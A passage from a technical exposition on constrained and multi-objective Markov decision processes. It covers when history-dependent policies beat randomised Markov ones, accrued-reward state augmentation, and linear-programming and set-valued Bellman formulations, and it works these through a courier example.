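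A random start cannot always replace random actions. In Main and Randour's counterexample, a machine with a single memory state tosses a fair coin at every step forever, which produces infinitely many different sequences of actions. If only the start is random and the process itself is deterministic, k starting states can produce at most k sequences. Replacing a random start with random actions is always possible but can require many more memory states. For a machine with M memory states and k possible starting states, Main and Randour's construction uses (M + 1)^k memory states, and they show that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable.

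These results concern processes that run forever. With a fixed horizon and finitely many contexts, a large enough machine can store the whole context, so the equivalence holds again, but the machine may need many memory states. For example, a courier who tosses a fair coin at each of ten steps needs one memory state if actions may be random. If only the starting memory state may be random, and the machine reads states and actions but not rewards, it needs at least 2^10 = 1,024 starting memory states.

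### Other meanings of "context"

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) uses "context" for a fixed parameter that determines the transition probabilities and rewards for a whole episode. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender and location. These features do not change during a visit, and the website may not know them. This kind of context is part of the environment, whereas the context of Wachi and colleagues is a record that grows at every step.

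The two are easy to confuse because a record of the past can be evidence about a hidden parameter. Suppose the courier's roads are icy or dry for the whole episode, with equal probability, and a fast step causes a collision with probability 3/4 on ice and 1/4 on dry roads. The first fast step causes a collision with probability 1/2. If it does, the probability of ice rises to 3/4, so another fast step causes a collision with probability 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8. In the original courier example, this probability is 1/2 whatever happened before, so the past shows how much the courier has delivered, hit and used but does not help predict what comes next.

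In the hidden-parameter problem, the probability of each parameter value, given the past, depends on which transitions occurred but not on their order. *MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a policy network that stores a sum of learned encodings, one for each past transition. Like the accrued reward, this sum drops the order of events, so the network cannot represent every history-dependent policy. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues prove that it can still represent an optimal policy for their problem, given enough memory dimensions and some continuity conditions.

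The terms overlap even more when the parameter is known from the start. Levy and colleagues call a map from the parameter and the current state to action probabilities a "context-dependent policy", which is Wachi and colleagues' term for a map from the whole partial history. The abbreviation CMDP can also stand for either a contextual or a constrained Markov decision process.

Jiang and colleagues introduced the term "contextual decision process", without "Markov", for a different model, in which the context is whatever information the policy takes as input. For an ordinary MDP, they use the state and step number as the context. This meaning is much closer to that of Wachi and colleagues, whose context is one possible choice of input. Jiang and colleagues contrast their context with the static parameter of Hallak and colleagues.

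Another of their examples is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation o_t but not the state. Here they take the context to be the observed history (o_1, a_1, r_1, …, o_t), which has the same form as x_t with observations in place of states. Earlier observations in a POMDP help the agent infer its current state, whereas in the setting of Wachi and colleagues the last entry of x_t already gives the state, so earlier entries provide no further information about it. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses "context space" as a second name for the set of single observations, although its policies take whole histories as input.

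A problem can have both a partly visible state and a fixed parameter. In *NASimJax* (2026), a system for training policies to test the security of computer networks, the agent sees only part of the state, and the "context" is the fixed parameter, drawn at the start of each episode.

Wachi and colleagues train a transformer as a policy. This type of neural network has a context window, the longest stretch of input it can use at once. They acknowledge that practical implementations often cut the history to a fixed length, but their analysis assumes that the network receives all of x_t. One reason to cut the history is to reduce computation. Hwang and colleagues point out that a transformer's total computation over an episode grows with the square of the episode's length.

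Cutting the history changes the policy class. Zhou and colleagues include the context length in the definition of a policy. With a length of 1, the policy receives only the current state and the desired remaining return. With a length of 3, a courier's policy at step 10 would receive steps 8 and 9 and the current state. Unlike an accrued-reward policy, it could act on the order of the last two outcomes, but it would have no record of a collision at step 3. A separate running total can restore part of the lost information. Policies conditioned on a target return keep one by subtracting each reward received from the target. Sometimes a short window is enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues mention Atari video games, where policies commonly use only the last four frames.

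## When remembering the past changes what a policy can achieve

A context-dependent policy can react to everything that has happened in the episode, but for every such policy there is a randomised Markov policy with the same value vector, however many rewards there are. Memory therefore makes new value vectors achievable only where a premise of this result, the reduction theorem, fails.

### The reduction theorem

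Take any context-dependent policy π, with finitely many states and actions. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability under π that the process is in state s at step t and the policy picks action a, and let μ_t(s) be the probability that it is in state s. The numbers μ_t(s, a) are the state-action frequencies of π. Define a Markov policy π′ by

π′(a | s, t) = P^π(a_t = a | s_t = s) = μ_t(s, a) / μ_t(s),

and let it do anything in a state that π never reaches at step t. In effect, π′ averages the behaviour of π over all contexts that end in s at step t, weighted by how often each occurs. The theorem is that π′ has the same state-action frequencies as π at every step, and therefore the same value vector.

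The proof is by induction. At step 1, both policies are in s_1. Suppose they reach each state with the same probability μ_t(s) at step t. Then π′ is in s and picks a with probability μ_t(s) · π′(a | s, t) = μ_t(s, a), just as π does. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so under both policies the probability of being in s′ at step t + 1 is

Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

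The state probabilities therefore agree at step t + 1 as well, and the argument repeats until the end of the episode.

For the value vector, let r̄(s, a) be the mean of the reward vectors that P_T draws for s and a. Expectations add, so

J(π) = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · r̄(s, a).

This formula depends on the policy only through its frequencies, which are the same for π and π′. It holds for each component of the reward separately, so the number of rewards makes no difference.

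Cyrus Derman and Ralph Strauch published the result about frequencies in a short note in 1966. Feinstein and colleagues credit the result for several rewards to Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, whose paper *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (2006) covers infinite horizons with discounting. In that setting, the Pareto-optimal history-dependent policies and the Pareto-optimal Markov policies produce the same set of value vectors.

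The constrained problem depends only on value vectors, so by the theorem, its best randomised Markov policy does as well as its best context-dependent one.

### Two courier policies with one value vector

Take the courier who goes fast at step 1 and then goes fast again only if there was no collision. This policy is in the second state at step 2 with certainty, and it goes fast there in half of all episodes. Its Markov counterpart is therefore "fast, then fast with probability 1/2". Both policies have n = 1.5 expected fast actions and the value vector (1.7, 0.75, 1), but their return vectors have different distributions:

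| Return vector | Fast, then fast only if no collision | Fast, then fast with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1.4, 1, 0.8) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (2, 0, 1.2) | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (2, 1, 1.2) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (2, 2, 1.2) | 0 | 1/8 |

The courier with memory never has two collisions in one episode. The courier without memory has two in 1/8 of episodes, but it also has none in 3/8 of episodes, compared with 1/4 for the courier with memory. The averages agree because the theorem guarantees that what happens at each individual step, including the reward vector r_t, has the same distribution under both policies. It does not guarantee the same joint distribution across the steps of an episode.

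### When the state leaves something out

The proof relies on the Markov property when it computes the next state from s and a alone. If the state omits a relevant fact, memory can improve the value vector itself.

For example, the previous section's courier can't tell icy roads from dry ones, and the two are equally likely. A fast step causes a collision with probability 3/4 on ice and 1/4 on dry roads. A courier who goes fast, then goes fast again only if there was no collision, has 3/4 + 1/4 · 3/4 = 0.9375 expected collisions on ice and 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/4 = 0.4375 on dry roads, or 0.6875 on average. The policy "fast, then fast with probability 1/2" delivers the same 1.7 and uses the same energy, but has 0.75 expected collisions. The first policy now dominates the second because a collision is evidence of ice.

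The remedy is to record the evidence in the state, which may require far fewer states than recording the full history. Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, study trials of two treatments with unknown success rates. The choice of treatment for the next participant may depend on all earlier treatments and outcomes. The order of the outcomes adds no evidence about the success rates, so Baas and colleagues use the numbers of participants and successes for each treatment as the state. After ten participants there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible histories but only 286 such states.

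With this state, Baas and colleagues maximise expected successes under several constraints. They draw on Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes to show that for any history-dependent policy that meets the constraints, some randomised Markov policy also meets them and has at least as many expected successes.

The theorem above does not fully cover their problem, because one constraint uses different transition probabilities from the objective. That constraint limits the probability of a false positive and is computed as if the two treatments were equally good, while the objective is not. A Markov policy that matches π under one kernel need not match it under another. For example, the courier's "probability 1/2" is right only when half of all fast steps cause a collision. On roads known to be icy, the courier with memory goes fast at step 2 only a quarter of the time.

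The match does carry over in the trials. Baas and colleagues show that the probability of reaching given counts is the product of two factors, one depending only on the policy and the other only on the assumed success rates. They can therefore reweight each constraint to use the same probabilities as the objective. This works if any counts with probability zero under the main assumptions also have probability zero under the constraint's assumptions.

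### Memory in place of a coin

The Markov policy π′ usually has to randomise, even when π is deterministic. Suppose the courier cannot randomise and must keep expected collisions at or below 0.75. A deterministic Markov policy has n = 0, 1 or 2. Always going fast exceeds the limit, with one expected collision, so the best allowed choice is n = 1, which delivers 1.4. The deterministic context-dependent policy "fast, then fast only if no collision" stays within the limit and delivers 1.7.

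This gain arises because the first collision happens half the time, so the courier can use it as a fair coin. The gain does not depend on caution after an accident. A courier who did the opposite, going fast again only after a collision, would have the same value vector, although a quarter of the episodes would then contain two collisions.

It is also the only source of randomness available to deterministic policies with memory, so they can reach only n = 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the limit on expected collisions is 0.6, the best of them delivers 1.4 again. A courier following a randomised Markov policy can go fast at step 1 and then go fast at step 2 with probability 0.2, which delivers 1.52.

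Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which it helps to remember an event that has no effect on later rewards or transitions. The process first moves to one of two states, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and from either of them to the same third state, all without reward. There, action a always gives a reward of 0, while action b gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the variance of the reward at or below 1/2. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state, the step and the accrued reward must always choose a or always choose b, and only a meets the limit. A policy that also depends on the earlier state can choose b if the process went through the first of the two states, and a otherwise. With p = 1/4, its reward has mean 0.25 and variance 0.4375.

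A policy cannot use its history as a source of randomness before anything random has happened. Feinstein and colleagues repeat an example from Chatterjee and colleagues in which the first action alone determines the expected costs. One action puts all the cost in the first component and the other puts it all in the second, so only a policy that randomises its first action can split the expected cost equally.

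The need for randomisation also explains why the theorem is consistent with Mifrani's counterexample to White's equations. In the counterexample, policies that remember earlier states can reach value vectors that no deterministic Markov policy can. By the reduction theorem, for each of these vectors, some randomised Markov policy can also reach it from the given starting state.

### Several starting states

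The induction began from a fixed initial state s_1. If the initial state is random, the theorem still holds for value vectors averaged over the possible initial states, but it can fail if one policy has to achieve a particular value vector from each of them.

Feinstein and colleagues show that remembering the past can change what a policy can achieve, using an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, l and r. Action l has cost vector (1, 0), action r has cost vector (0, 1), and the choice of action does not affect the next state. They ask for a policy that always chooses l when it starts in A and always chooses r when it starts in B. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but no Markov policy meets both.

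A two-step version shows why. Let the second state be A or B with equal probability, whatever the first was. A history-dependent policy can pick l at both steps after starting in A, for a total cost of (2, 0), and r at both steps after starting in B, for (0, 2). A Markov policy can use only the current state at step 2, which gives no information about the starting state. If it picks l in A and r in B at step 1 and tosses a fair coin at step 2, the expected totals are (1.5, 0.5) from A and (0.5, 1.5) from B. When the two starts are equally likely, both policies have the same average, (1, 1), as the theorem requires.

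This matters when one policy is evaluated separately from each of many starting states. Wachi and colleagues start from a single fixed state, so the problem does not arise in their work.

### Policies that ignore the step number

The Markov policy π′ may depend on the step as well as the current state. Requiring a policy to be stationary, so that it depends only on the current state, can make it perform worse even with a single reward.

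Suppose a courier at a depot has two steps left. A local trip earns 1 and returns to the depot. A long trip earns 3 and ends in a town with no parcels, where every action earns 0. The best plan is a local trip followed by a long one, which earns 4. A deterministic stationary courier makes two local trips and earns 2, or leaves on the long trip at once and earns 3. One who takes the long trip with probability q whenever at the depot expects to earn

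3q + (1 − q)(1 + 3q + (1 − q)) = 2 + 3q − 2q².

The maximum is 3.125, at q = 3/4, which is still well below 4.

A policy that needs to know the step number does not always need to remember past rewards, though the two needs are easy to confuse. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, motivate the use of accrued rewards with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. A ride in A earns (1, 0), a ride in B earns (0, 1), and driving between them takes a step. The taxi starts in A with three steps left, so it can finish with (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). To get the balanced total (1, 1), it has to give a ride in A, drive to B and give a ride there. A stationary policy cannot do this reliably, because the taxi has to do two different things in A. But nothing in the example is random, so a Markov policy that knows the step number can follow the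 plan without remembering any reward.

### Aims other than an expected sum

The last step of the proof relies on the value vector being an expected sum. Many reasonable aims are not expected sums, and they depend on how the time steps behave jointly.

The clearest case is another example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a second state, where the policy can choose a fixed reward of 0 or 1. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, subject to the total having zero variance.

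A Markov policy that ever enters the second state cannot meet this condition, because its second reward is independent of the first and so cannot cancel the first reward's variation. The best Markov policy therefore ends the episode immediately and earns 0. A policy that conditions on the accrued reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its total is always 1. The reduction theorem guarantees a Markov policy with the same mean, which chooses the second reward by tossing a coin, but its total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

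A safety rule that must hold in every episode has the same effect. Suppose the courier must never have two collisions in one episode. A Markov courier who goes fast with probability p_1 at step 1 and p_2 at step 2 has two collisions with probability p_1 · p_2 / 4, so one of the two probabilities must be zero. The best Markov courier that obeys the rule delivers 1.4. A courier with memory can go fast at step 1 and go fast again at step 2 only if there was no collision, which obeys the rule and delivers 1.7.

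A more general aim is a utility function u that turns a vector of totals into one number. There are two ways to apply it:

- The utility of the expected return, u(J(π)), averages over episodes first and then applies u.
- The expected utility of the return, E^π[u(R̂)], applies u to each episode and then averages.

The multi-objective literature calls these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. They are equal when u is a weighted sum. For any other u, the first still depends only on the value vector, so the reduction theorem applies and remembering the past doesn't help. The second depends on the distribution of the return vector.

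Suppose the courier's utility is the amount delivered, minus 2 for every collision beyond the first, so u(x) = x_1 − 2 · max(0, x_2 − 1).

| Policy | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fast, then fast with probability 1/2 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| Fast, then fast only if no collision | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Always fast | 2 | 1.5 |

By the first measure, always going fast is best, because it causes one collision on average and the penalty applies only above one collision. By the second, the policy with memory is best, and no Markov policy has an expected utility above 1.5.

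Peng and colleagues note that the gap between the two measures can be extreme. If u is the product of two rewards, a policy that earns (10, 0) in half of its episodes and (0, 10) in the rest has an expected return of (5, 5), which has a utility of 25, but every episode has a utility of 0. They consider the utility of the expected return suitable for decisions that repeat many times, where good and bad episodes can offset each other. It is poorly suited to cases where each episode matters by itself, for instance when each affects a different person. Policies conditioned on a target return vector also aim at the outcome of a single episode, so the reduction theorem does not make their memory redundant.

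### Adding the accrued reward to the state

For any aim that depends only on the return vector, a policy needs to remember no more of the context than the accrued reward w_t, the current state and the step number.

This follows from treating the pair (s_t, w_t) as the state of a larger process. One draw (r_t, s_{t+1}) from P_T(s_t, a_t) gives the next pair, (s_{t+1}, w_t + r_t), so the next pair's distribution depends only on the current pair and the action. The larger process is therefore Markov, and the reduction theorem applies. For every context-dependent policy, there is a randomised policy that uses only s_t, w_t and t and reaches every pair with the same probability at every step. The second entry of the final pair, w_{H+1}, is the return vector R̂, so both policies give R̂ the same distribution. They also give the same value for every quantity that depends only on this distribution,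 including expected utilities, variances and the probability of two collisions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this for a single reward, and the argument is the same for m rewards.

Suppose a courier with three steps goes fast in the first two, then goes fast at step 3 only if the first step caused no collision. The matching policy sets the speed at step 3 using only the accrued reward, which gives the number of collisions but not when they happened. It goes fast after no collisions and slow after two. After one, the collision is equally likely to have happened at either step, so the policy goes fast with probability 1/2. The return vector has the same distribution under both policies.

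An aim that depends on the order of events needs a different summary of the past. To avoid colliding in two consecutive steps, for example, the courier has to remember whether it collided in the last one.

With the larger state, expected utility can be maximised by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let V(s, w, k) be the best expected utility from state s with accrued reward w and k steps left. Then V(s, w, 0) = u(w), and

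V(s, w, k) = max_a E[V(s′, w + r, k − 1)], where (r, s′) ~ P_T(s, a).

Peng and colleagues prove a version of this recursion for fixed reward functions and mention random rewards as future work. For the joint kernel, the average runs over reward vectors as well as next states. In the courier example with the utility above, going slow is best after a collision and gives a total utility of 1.4. After a fast step without a collision, going fast is best and gives a total utility of 2. Going fast at step 1 is therefore worth (1.4 + 2)/2 = 1.7, while going slow is worth 1.4.

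The recursion picks a single best action for each s, w and k, so a deterministic policy is enough to maximise an expected utility. Variance needs an extra step, because it is not the expected value of any fixed function of the return. Xia and Yu maximise the mean return minus λ times its variance, and use the fact that the variance of a random number X is the smallest value of E[(X − y)²] over all constants y. For a fixed y, the recursion can maximise the expected value of the utility R̂ − λ(R̂ − y)². The remaining step is to search for the best y.

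The procedure alternates between setting y to the mean return of the current policy and finding the best policy for that y. Each round improves the result, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum because the best achievable value can have several peaks as y varies.

The optimal policy of Xia and Yu is deterministic, whereas Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that randomisation can help. The results differ because Xia and Yu subtract a penalty for variance, while Mannor and Tsitsiklis set a limit on it. If the choice between a and b in their earlier example came at the first step, a deterministic policy would have to pick a and earn 0, while a policy that picked b with probability 1/4 would stay within the limit and earn 0.25 on average.

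### The cost of a larger state

If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, a single accrued reward takes at most 2KH + 1 values over H steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis conclude that the larger process has at most |S| · (2KH + 1) states. With m rewards, the same count gives a bound of |S| · (2KH + 1)^m. For K = 1 and H = 10, the bound is 21 times the original number of states with one reward and 9,261 times with three.

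For other rewards, the number of states can grow exponentially with the horizon H. For example, if the reward at step t is either 0 or 2^{t−1}, every sequence of rewards has a different sum. There are then 2^H possible totals, and storing the accrued reward takes no less memory than storing the full sequence.

A policy that ignores the accrued reward is smaller, but the best such policy can be harder to find. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study whether some policy gives a total reward with at least a given mean and at most a given variance. This problem is NP-hard for every class of policies they consider, and for Markov policies it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small. If the state includes the accrued reward and the rewards are small integers, linear programming can efficiently decide whether some policy has a given mean and at most a given variance.

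Peng and colleagues reduce the number of states by rounding each component of w down to a multiple of a step size α. The running time of their algorithm grows with |S|² · |A| · (H/α)^m. It is exponential in the number of rewards but not in the horizon, whereas the time to search through all histories grows at least as fast as |S|^H. Their error guarantee requires a utility function without jumps, so that a small rounding error in w can change the utility only slightly. A strict rule such as "never two collisions" creates a jump. For the courier, one could avoid the problem by counting collisions exactly and rounding only delivery and energy.

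They also suggest that neural networks could take the accrued reward as an input, replacing models that read the whole past trajectory. The theory supports this for aims that depend only on the return vector, if the state is Markov.

### Accrued rewards in research on fairness

Recent work on fairness treats each reward dimension as the benefit to one user or group. If the utility function favours balance, the rewards accrued so far matter, because the policy can use them to help whoever has received least.

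Peng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers and 100 steps per episode. When the utility was the geometric mean of the rewards, the algorithm scored 7.56 with two queues, against 6.41 for the best alternative, and 2.31 with five queues, against 1.18. A method based on an equally weighted sum scored 0 in both cases. The algorithm did less well when the utility was the reward of the worst-served queue. With two queues, it scored 3.0, while a simpler method that switches between policies, each optimal for one queue, scored 4.07. An exact solution would score at least as high as any other policy on the measure it maximises, so some approximation in the algorithm must have lowered its score.

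Because these environments were deterministic, the best plan from a fixed start is a fixed sequence of actions, which a Markov policy can carry out. The experiments show that tracking accrued rewards helps an algorithm find good plans, but not that the finished policy must depend on those rewards.

The same distinction applies in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025), which measures fairness with a generalised Gini welfare function. The function sorts the users' totals from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest total. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and two users have so far received (10, 0). One action adds (0, 10) and the other adds (5, 5). The first action scores 2 and the second scores 5 if only future rewards are counted. But when past rewards are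 included, the first action brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7, so the first action is fairer.

Siddique and colleagues use the example to argue for policies that depend on accrued rewards. A policy needs this memory when the earlier rewards vary between episodes, for instance when half of the episodes reach this point with (10, 0) and half with (0, 10). If every episode reaches it with (10, 0), a stationary policy that always picks the first action also ends with (10, 10). Their formal proposition concerns the welfare of the expected return, and by the reduction theorem, a randomised Markov policy can match any history-dependent policy on that measure from a given start.

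They also trained three methods: one with stationary policies, one that adds accrued rewards to the state, and one that does this and also randomizes its actions. The test problems were conserving sea otters and the abalones they eat, collecting three resources on a grid, and advertising seven products. All three methods scored higher on welfare than the existing methods in the comparison. In the conservation problem, the method with accrued rewards also beat the stationary one. The current populations in that problem do not reveal the earlier ones, so the accrued rewards give the policy new information.

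In the grid problem, the state already contains the number of each resource collected so far, which is the accrued rewards in another form. Adding the accrued rewards to the policy's input still raised the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible value vectors the learned policies dominate, from 1.69 million to 2.04 million. The improvement therefore probably comes from changes in how the method learns rather than from better memory.

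## The set of achievable reward vectors and how a policy is chosen from it

Every policy has a value vector J(π), and the achievable set is the set of all these vectors. For the courier, this set is the line segment from (0.8, 0, 0.4), where n = 0, to (2, 1, 1.2), where n = 2.

With finitely many states and actions, the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a segment, a polygon or a cube. Each corner is the reward vector of some deterministic policy, while the points in between usually require randomisation.

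### The linear programme over state-action frequencies

The polytope comes from the previous section's state-action frequencies μ_t(s, a). Markov policies reach every achievable value vector, and J(π) is a linear function of the frequencies. The frequencies of any policy are non-negative and satisfy

Σ_a μ_1(s_1, a) = 1, and

Σ_a μ_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ and every t from 1 to H − 1.

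The first equation starts the process in s_1, so all other states have frequency zero at step 1. The other equations are flow constraints, which require the probability of being in s′ at step t + 1 to equal the total probability that flows into s′ from step t.

Mifrani and Noll prove the converse, that any non-negative numbers satisfying these equations are the frequencies of some Markov policy. The previous section's formula for π′ recovers that policy.

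Searching over policies therefore becomes a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Good standard solvers exist for such problems. The ten-step courier problem has 1,024 deterministic Markov policies, but its linear programme has only 20 variables and 10 equations.

The set of possible frequencies is a polytope because finitely many linear conditions define it and each frequency lies between 0 and 1. The set of achievable reward vectors is the image of this polytope under a linear map, so it is also a polytope.

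A counting argument shows why the corners come from deterministic policies. At a corner of such a set, there are at most as many positive variables as equations. There is one equation for each state and step that the policy can reach, and the equations for unreachable states don't count because they contain only zeros. Each reachable state and step needs at least one positive frequency, because the policy must take some action there. Each therefore has exactly one, which means the policy always takes the same action at that state and step.

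The courier's frequencies depend on two probabilities, those of going fast at step 1 and at step 2. The possible pairs form a unit square whose four corners are the four deterministic Markov policies. The value vector depends only on the sum of the two probabilities, so the square maps to a line segment. "Always slow" and "always fast" give the endpoints, and both policies with one fast action give the midpoint, (1.4, 0.5, 0.8). A deterministic policy's value vector therefore need not be a corner of the achievable set.

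### How many deterministic policies a mixture needs

A mixed strategy draws a deterministic policy at random before the episode. Its value vector is the average of the possible policies' value vectors, weighted by their probabilities. For example, drawing "always slow" with probability 3/8 and "always fast" with probability 5/8 gives n = 1.25.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in m-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of those points. In a plane, for instance, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. So a random draw from at most m + 1 deterministic policies is enough for any achievable value vector. A Pareto-optimal vector needs at most m policies, because it lies on a face of dimension at most m − 1 on the polytope's boundary.

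Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that the limit of m + 1 deterministic strategies per mixture also holds for payoffs other than sums of rewards. The payoffs can be any functions of a complete, possibly infinite run, as long as every strategy gives them a finite expectation. The achievable set may then have a curved boundary. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1 at every step, the sequence gives the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x, 1 − x²). The payoffs of the deterministic strategies form an arc on which every point is Pareto-optimal, so no finite list of corners describes the achievable set. Mixing at most three deterministic strategies is still enough to achieve any vector in the set.

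The proof relies in part on lexicographic comparison, in which each payoff matters only when all earlier ones are tied. For every strategy, some deterministic strategy is at least as good under this comparison. This result fails if expectations can be infinite. Finite mixtures can then approximate every achievable vector but may not match it exactly.

Main and Randour illustrate the need for mixtures with a commuter who can cycle to work or try to take the train during a strike. In Randour's account of the example, the train runs late with probability 3/4. The commuter wants more than a 90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes and an average journey of less than 27 minutes. Always taking the train is quick enough on average, but the journey exceeds 40 minutes too often. Trying the train twice and then cycling meets the 40-minute target, but the average journey is too long. Every other deterministic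 strategy also fails. The commuter can meet both targets by choosing randomly between the first two strategies once, before leaving home.

Like the courier's thresholds, both targets concern averages. On any particular day, the commuter follows a plan that would fail if used every day.

### A Bellman equation for sets

Linear programming treats all steps at once. The other classical approach is the Bellman equation, which relates the best value now to the best value one step later. With a single cost c, a discount factor γ and no final step, it is

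V*(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [c(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)].

With several costs, the minimum has no clear meaning, because neither of two cost vectors need be better than the other. Feinstein and colleagues therefore replace the optimal value function V* with a set 𝕍*, which contains the value function of every randomised Markov policy. Each member V gives the expected discounted cost vector of one policy from every starting state. They prove that

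𝕍* = { s ↦ Σ_a d(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [C(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] : d any decision rule, V in 𝕍* }.

The right-hand side builds these functions in four stages:

- Choose any V in 𝕍*. It belongs to some policy, which will take over after the first step.
- Add the cost vector of the first step, C(s, a, s′), to the discounted cost of everything after it, γV(s′).
- Choose any rule d for the first step, which may be random, and average over its actions and the possible next states.
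- Collect the functions that result from every combination of d and V.

The equation holds because every policy consists of a rule for the first step and a policy for the remaining steps, and every such pair is a policy. The equation discards no cost vectors, so 𝕍* also contains dominated ones, and the Pareto comparison comes afterwards.

With a finite horizon, the same recursion starts from zero after the last step and works backwards. At step 2, the courier can achieve any point on the segment from (0.4, 0, 0.2) to (1, 0.5, 0.6). The rewards available at step 1 form the same segment. Adding every point available at step 1 to every point available at step 2 gives the full achievable set, which is the segment from (0.8, 0, 0.4) to (2, 1, 1.2).

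With no last step to work backward from, 𝕍* has to be found as a fixed point, a set that the right-hand side maps to itself. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, which has exactly one fixed point, the set version has several. The smallest is the empty set, because the right-hand side is empty when there is no V to choose.

There are other fixed points besides the empty one. In an endless, discounted courier problem, some policies go slow forever from some step onwards. Putting any rule in front of such a policy gives another of the same kind, so the value functions of these policies also form a fixed point. This set excludes the value of always going fast, although its members come arbitrarily close to it.

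Feinstein and colleagues prove that 𝕍* is the greatest fixed point, meaning that it contains all the others. By the equation, any function v in a bounded fixed point equals the cost of one step under some rule d_0 plus the discounted value of another function in the same set. That function splits in the same way, with a rule d_1, and so on. After k steps, v is the expected cost of using d_0 to d_{k−1} plus γ^k times a bounded quantity. This last term shrinks to zero as k grows, so v is the value function of the policy (d_0, d_1, …) and belongs to 𝕍*.

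The fixed point becomes unique if we consider only non-empty, closed, bounded sets. Applying the right-hand side to two such sets reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so two different sets cannot both be fixed points.

Feinstein and colleagues work with a set of functions because vectors chosen separately for each starting state may belong to different policies, as in the previous section's example with states A and B. They show that the separate sets for each state also satisfy a recursion, in which V may combine vectors from different policies, one for each possible next state. The resulting policy has to remember which state the first step led to, but for any one starting state, a Markov policy can match its cost vector. The separate sets are therefore enough when the starting state is fixed.

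### Choosing by weights

Knowing the achievable set does not settle which policy to use. The simplest method is to give each reward dimension a weight and maximise the weighted sum. If w_1 is the value of a unit of delivery, w_2 the price of a collision and w_3 the price of a unit of energy, the courier's score is

w_1(0.8 + 0.6n) − w_2 · 0.5n − w_3(0.4 + 0.4n) = 0.8w_1 − 0.4w_3 + n(0.6w_1 − 0.5w_2 − 0.4w_3).

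This is a straight line in n. If the bracket is positive, the best choice is n = 2, and if it is negative, the best choice is n = 0. If it is zero, all policies tie, so no weighting makes n = 1.25 the only best choice. Suppose w_1 = 1 and w_3 = 0.5, so that the bracket equals 0.4 − 0.5w_2. The courier should always go fast when the collision weight w_2 is 0.79 and always go slow when it is 0.81. At 0.8, every policy scores 0.6.

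A weighted sum over a polytope is maximised either at a single corner or along a whole edge or face. Mifrani and Noll prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. So weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal vector, but one that is not a corner always ties with others. The weights must be strictly positive because a zero weight can let dominated policies tie for the maximum. If energy had zero weight, for example, the courier's wasteful third gear from the background section would score the same as going slow.

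Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) point out in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that a tiny change in the weights can cause an abrupt switch between policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) note in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward measured on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

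### Choosing by thresholds

The constrained problem is to maximise J_1 with a limit on every other J_k, and its solution can lie between corners. If the limit is 0.625 expected collisions, the courier's best choice is n = 1.25, with value vector (1.55, 0.625, 0.9).

Baas and colleagues see a practical advantage in constraints because adding one predictably narrows the set of allowed policies, while the effect of adding a penalty to the objective is harder to foresee. In their clinical trials, a weighted sum would also require specifying how many successful treatments offset one false positive.

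In the linear programme, each threshold adds one linear inequality:

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · r̄_k(s, a) ≤ b_k,

where r̄_k(s, a) is the mean of the k-th reward for action a in state s. If any policy meets the thresholds, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the smaller polytope that remains. The earlier count then shows how much randomisation it needs. Each threshold adds one equation, once an extra variable records the unused part of the limit, so m − 1 thresholds allow m − 1 more positive variables. An unused part takes up one of these itself. What remains is at most one extra action for each threshold that the solution meets exactly, so some optimal policy makes at most that many randomised choices.

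With the limit of 0.625 collisions, for example, the courier can go fast at step 1 and then go fast with probability 1/4 at step 2. Going fast with probability 5/8 at each step is equally good but requires randomising at both steps instead of one. The threshold determines the value vector here, but more than one policy achieves it.

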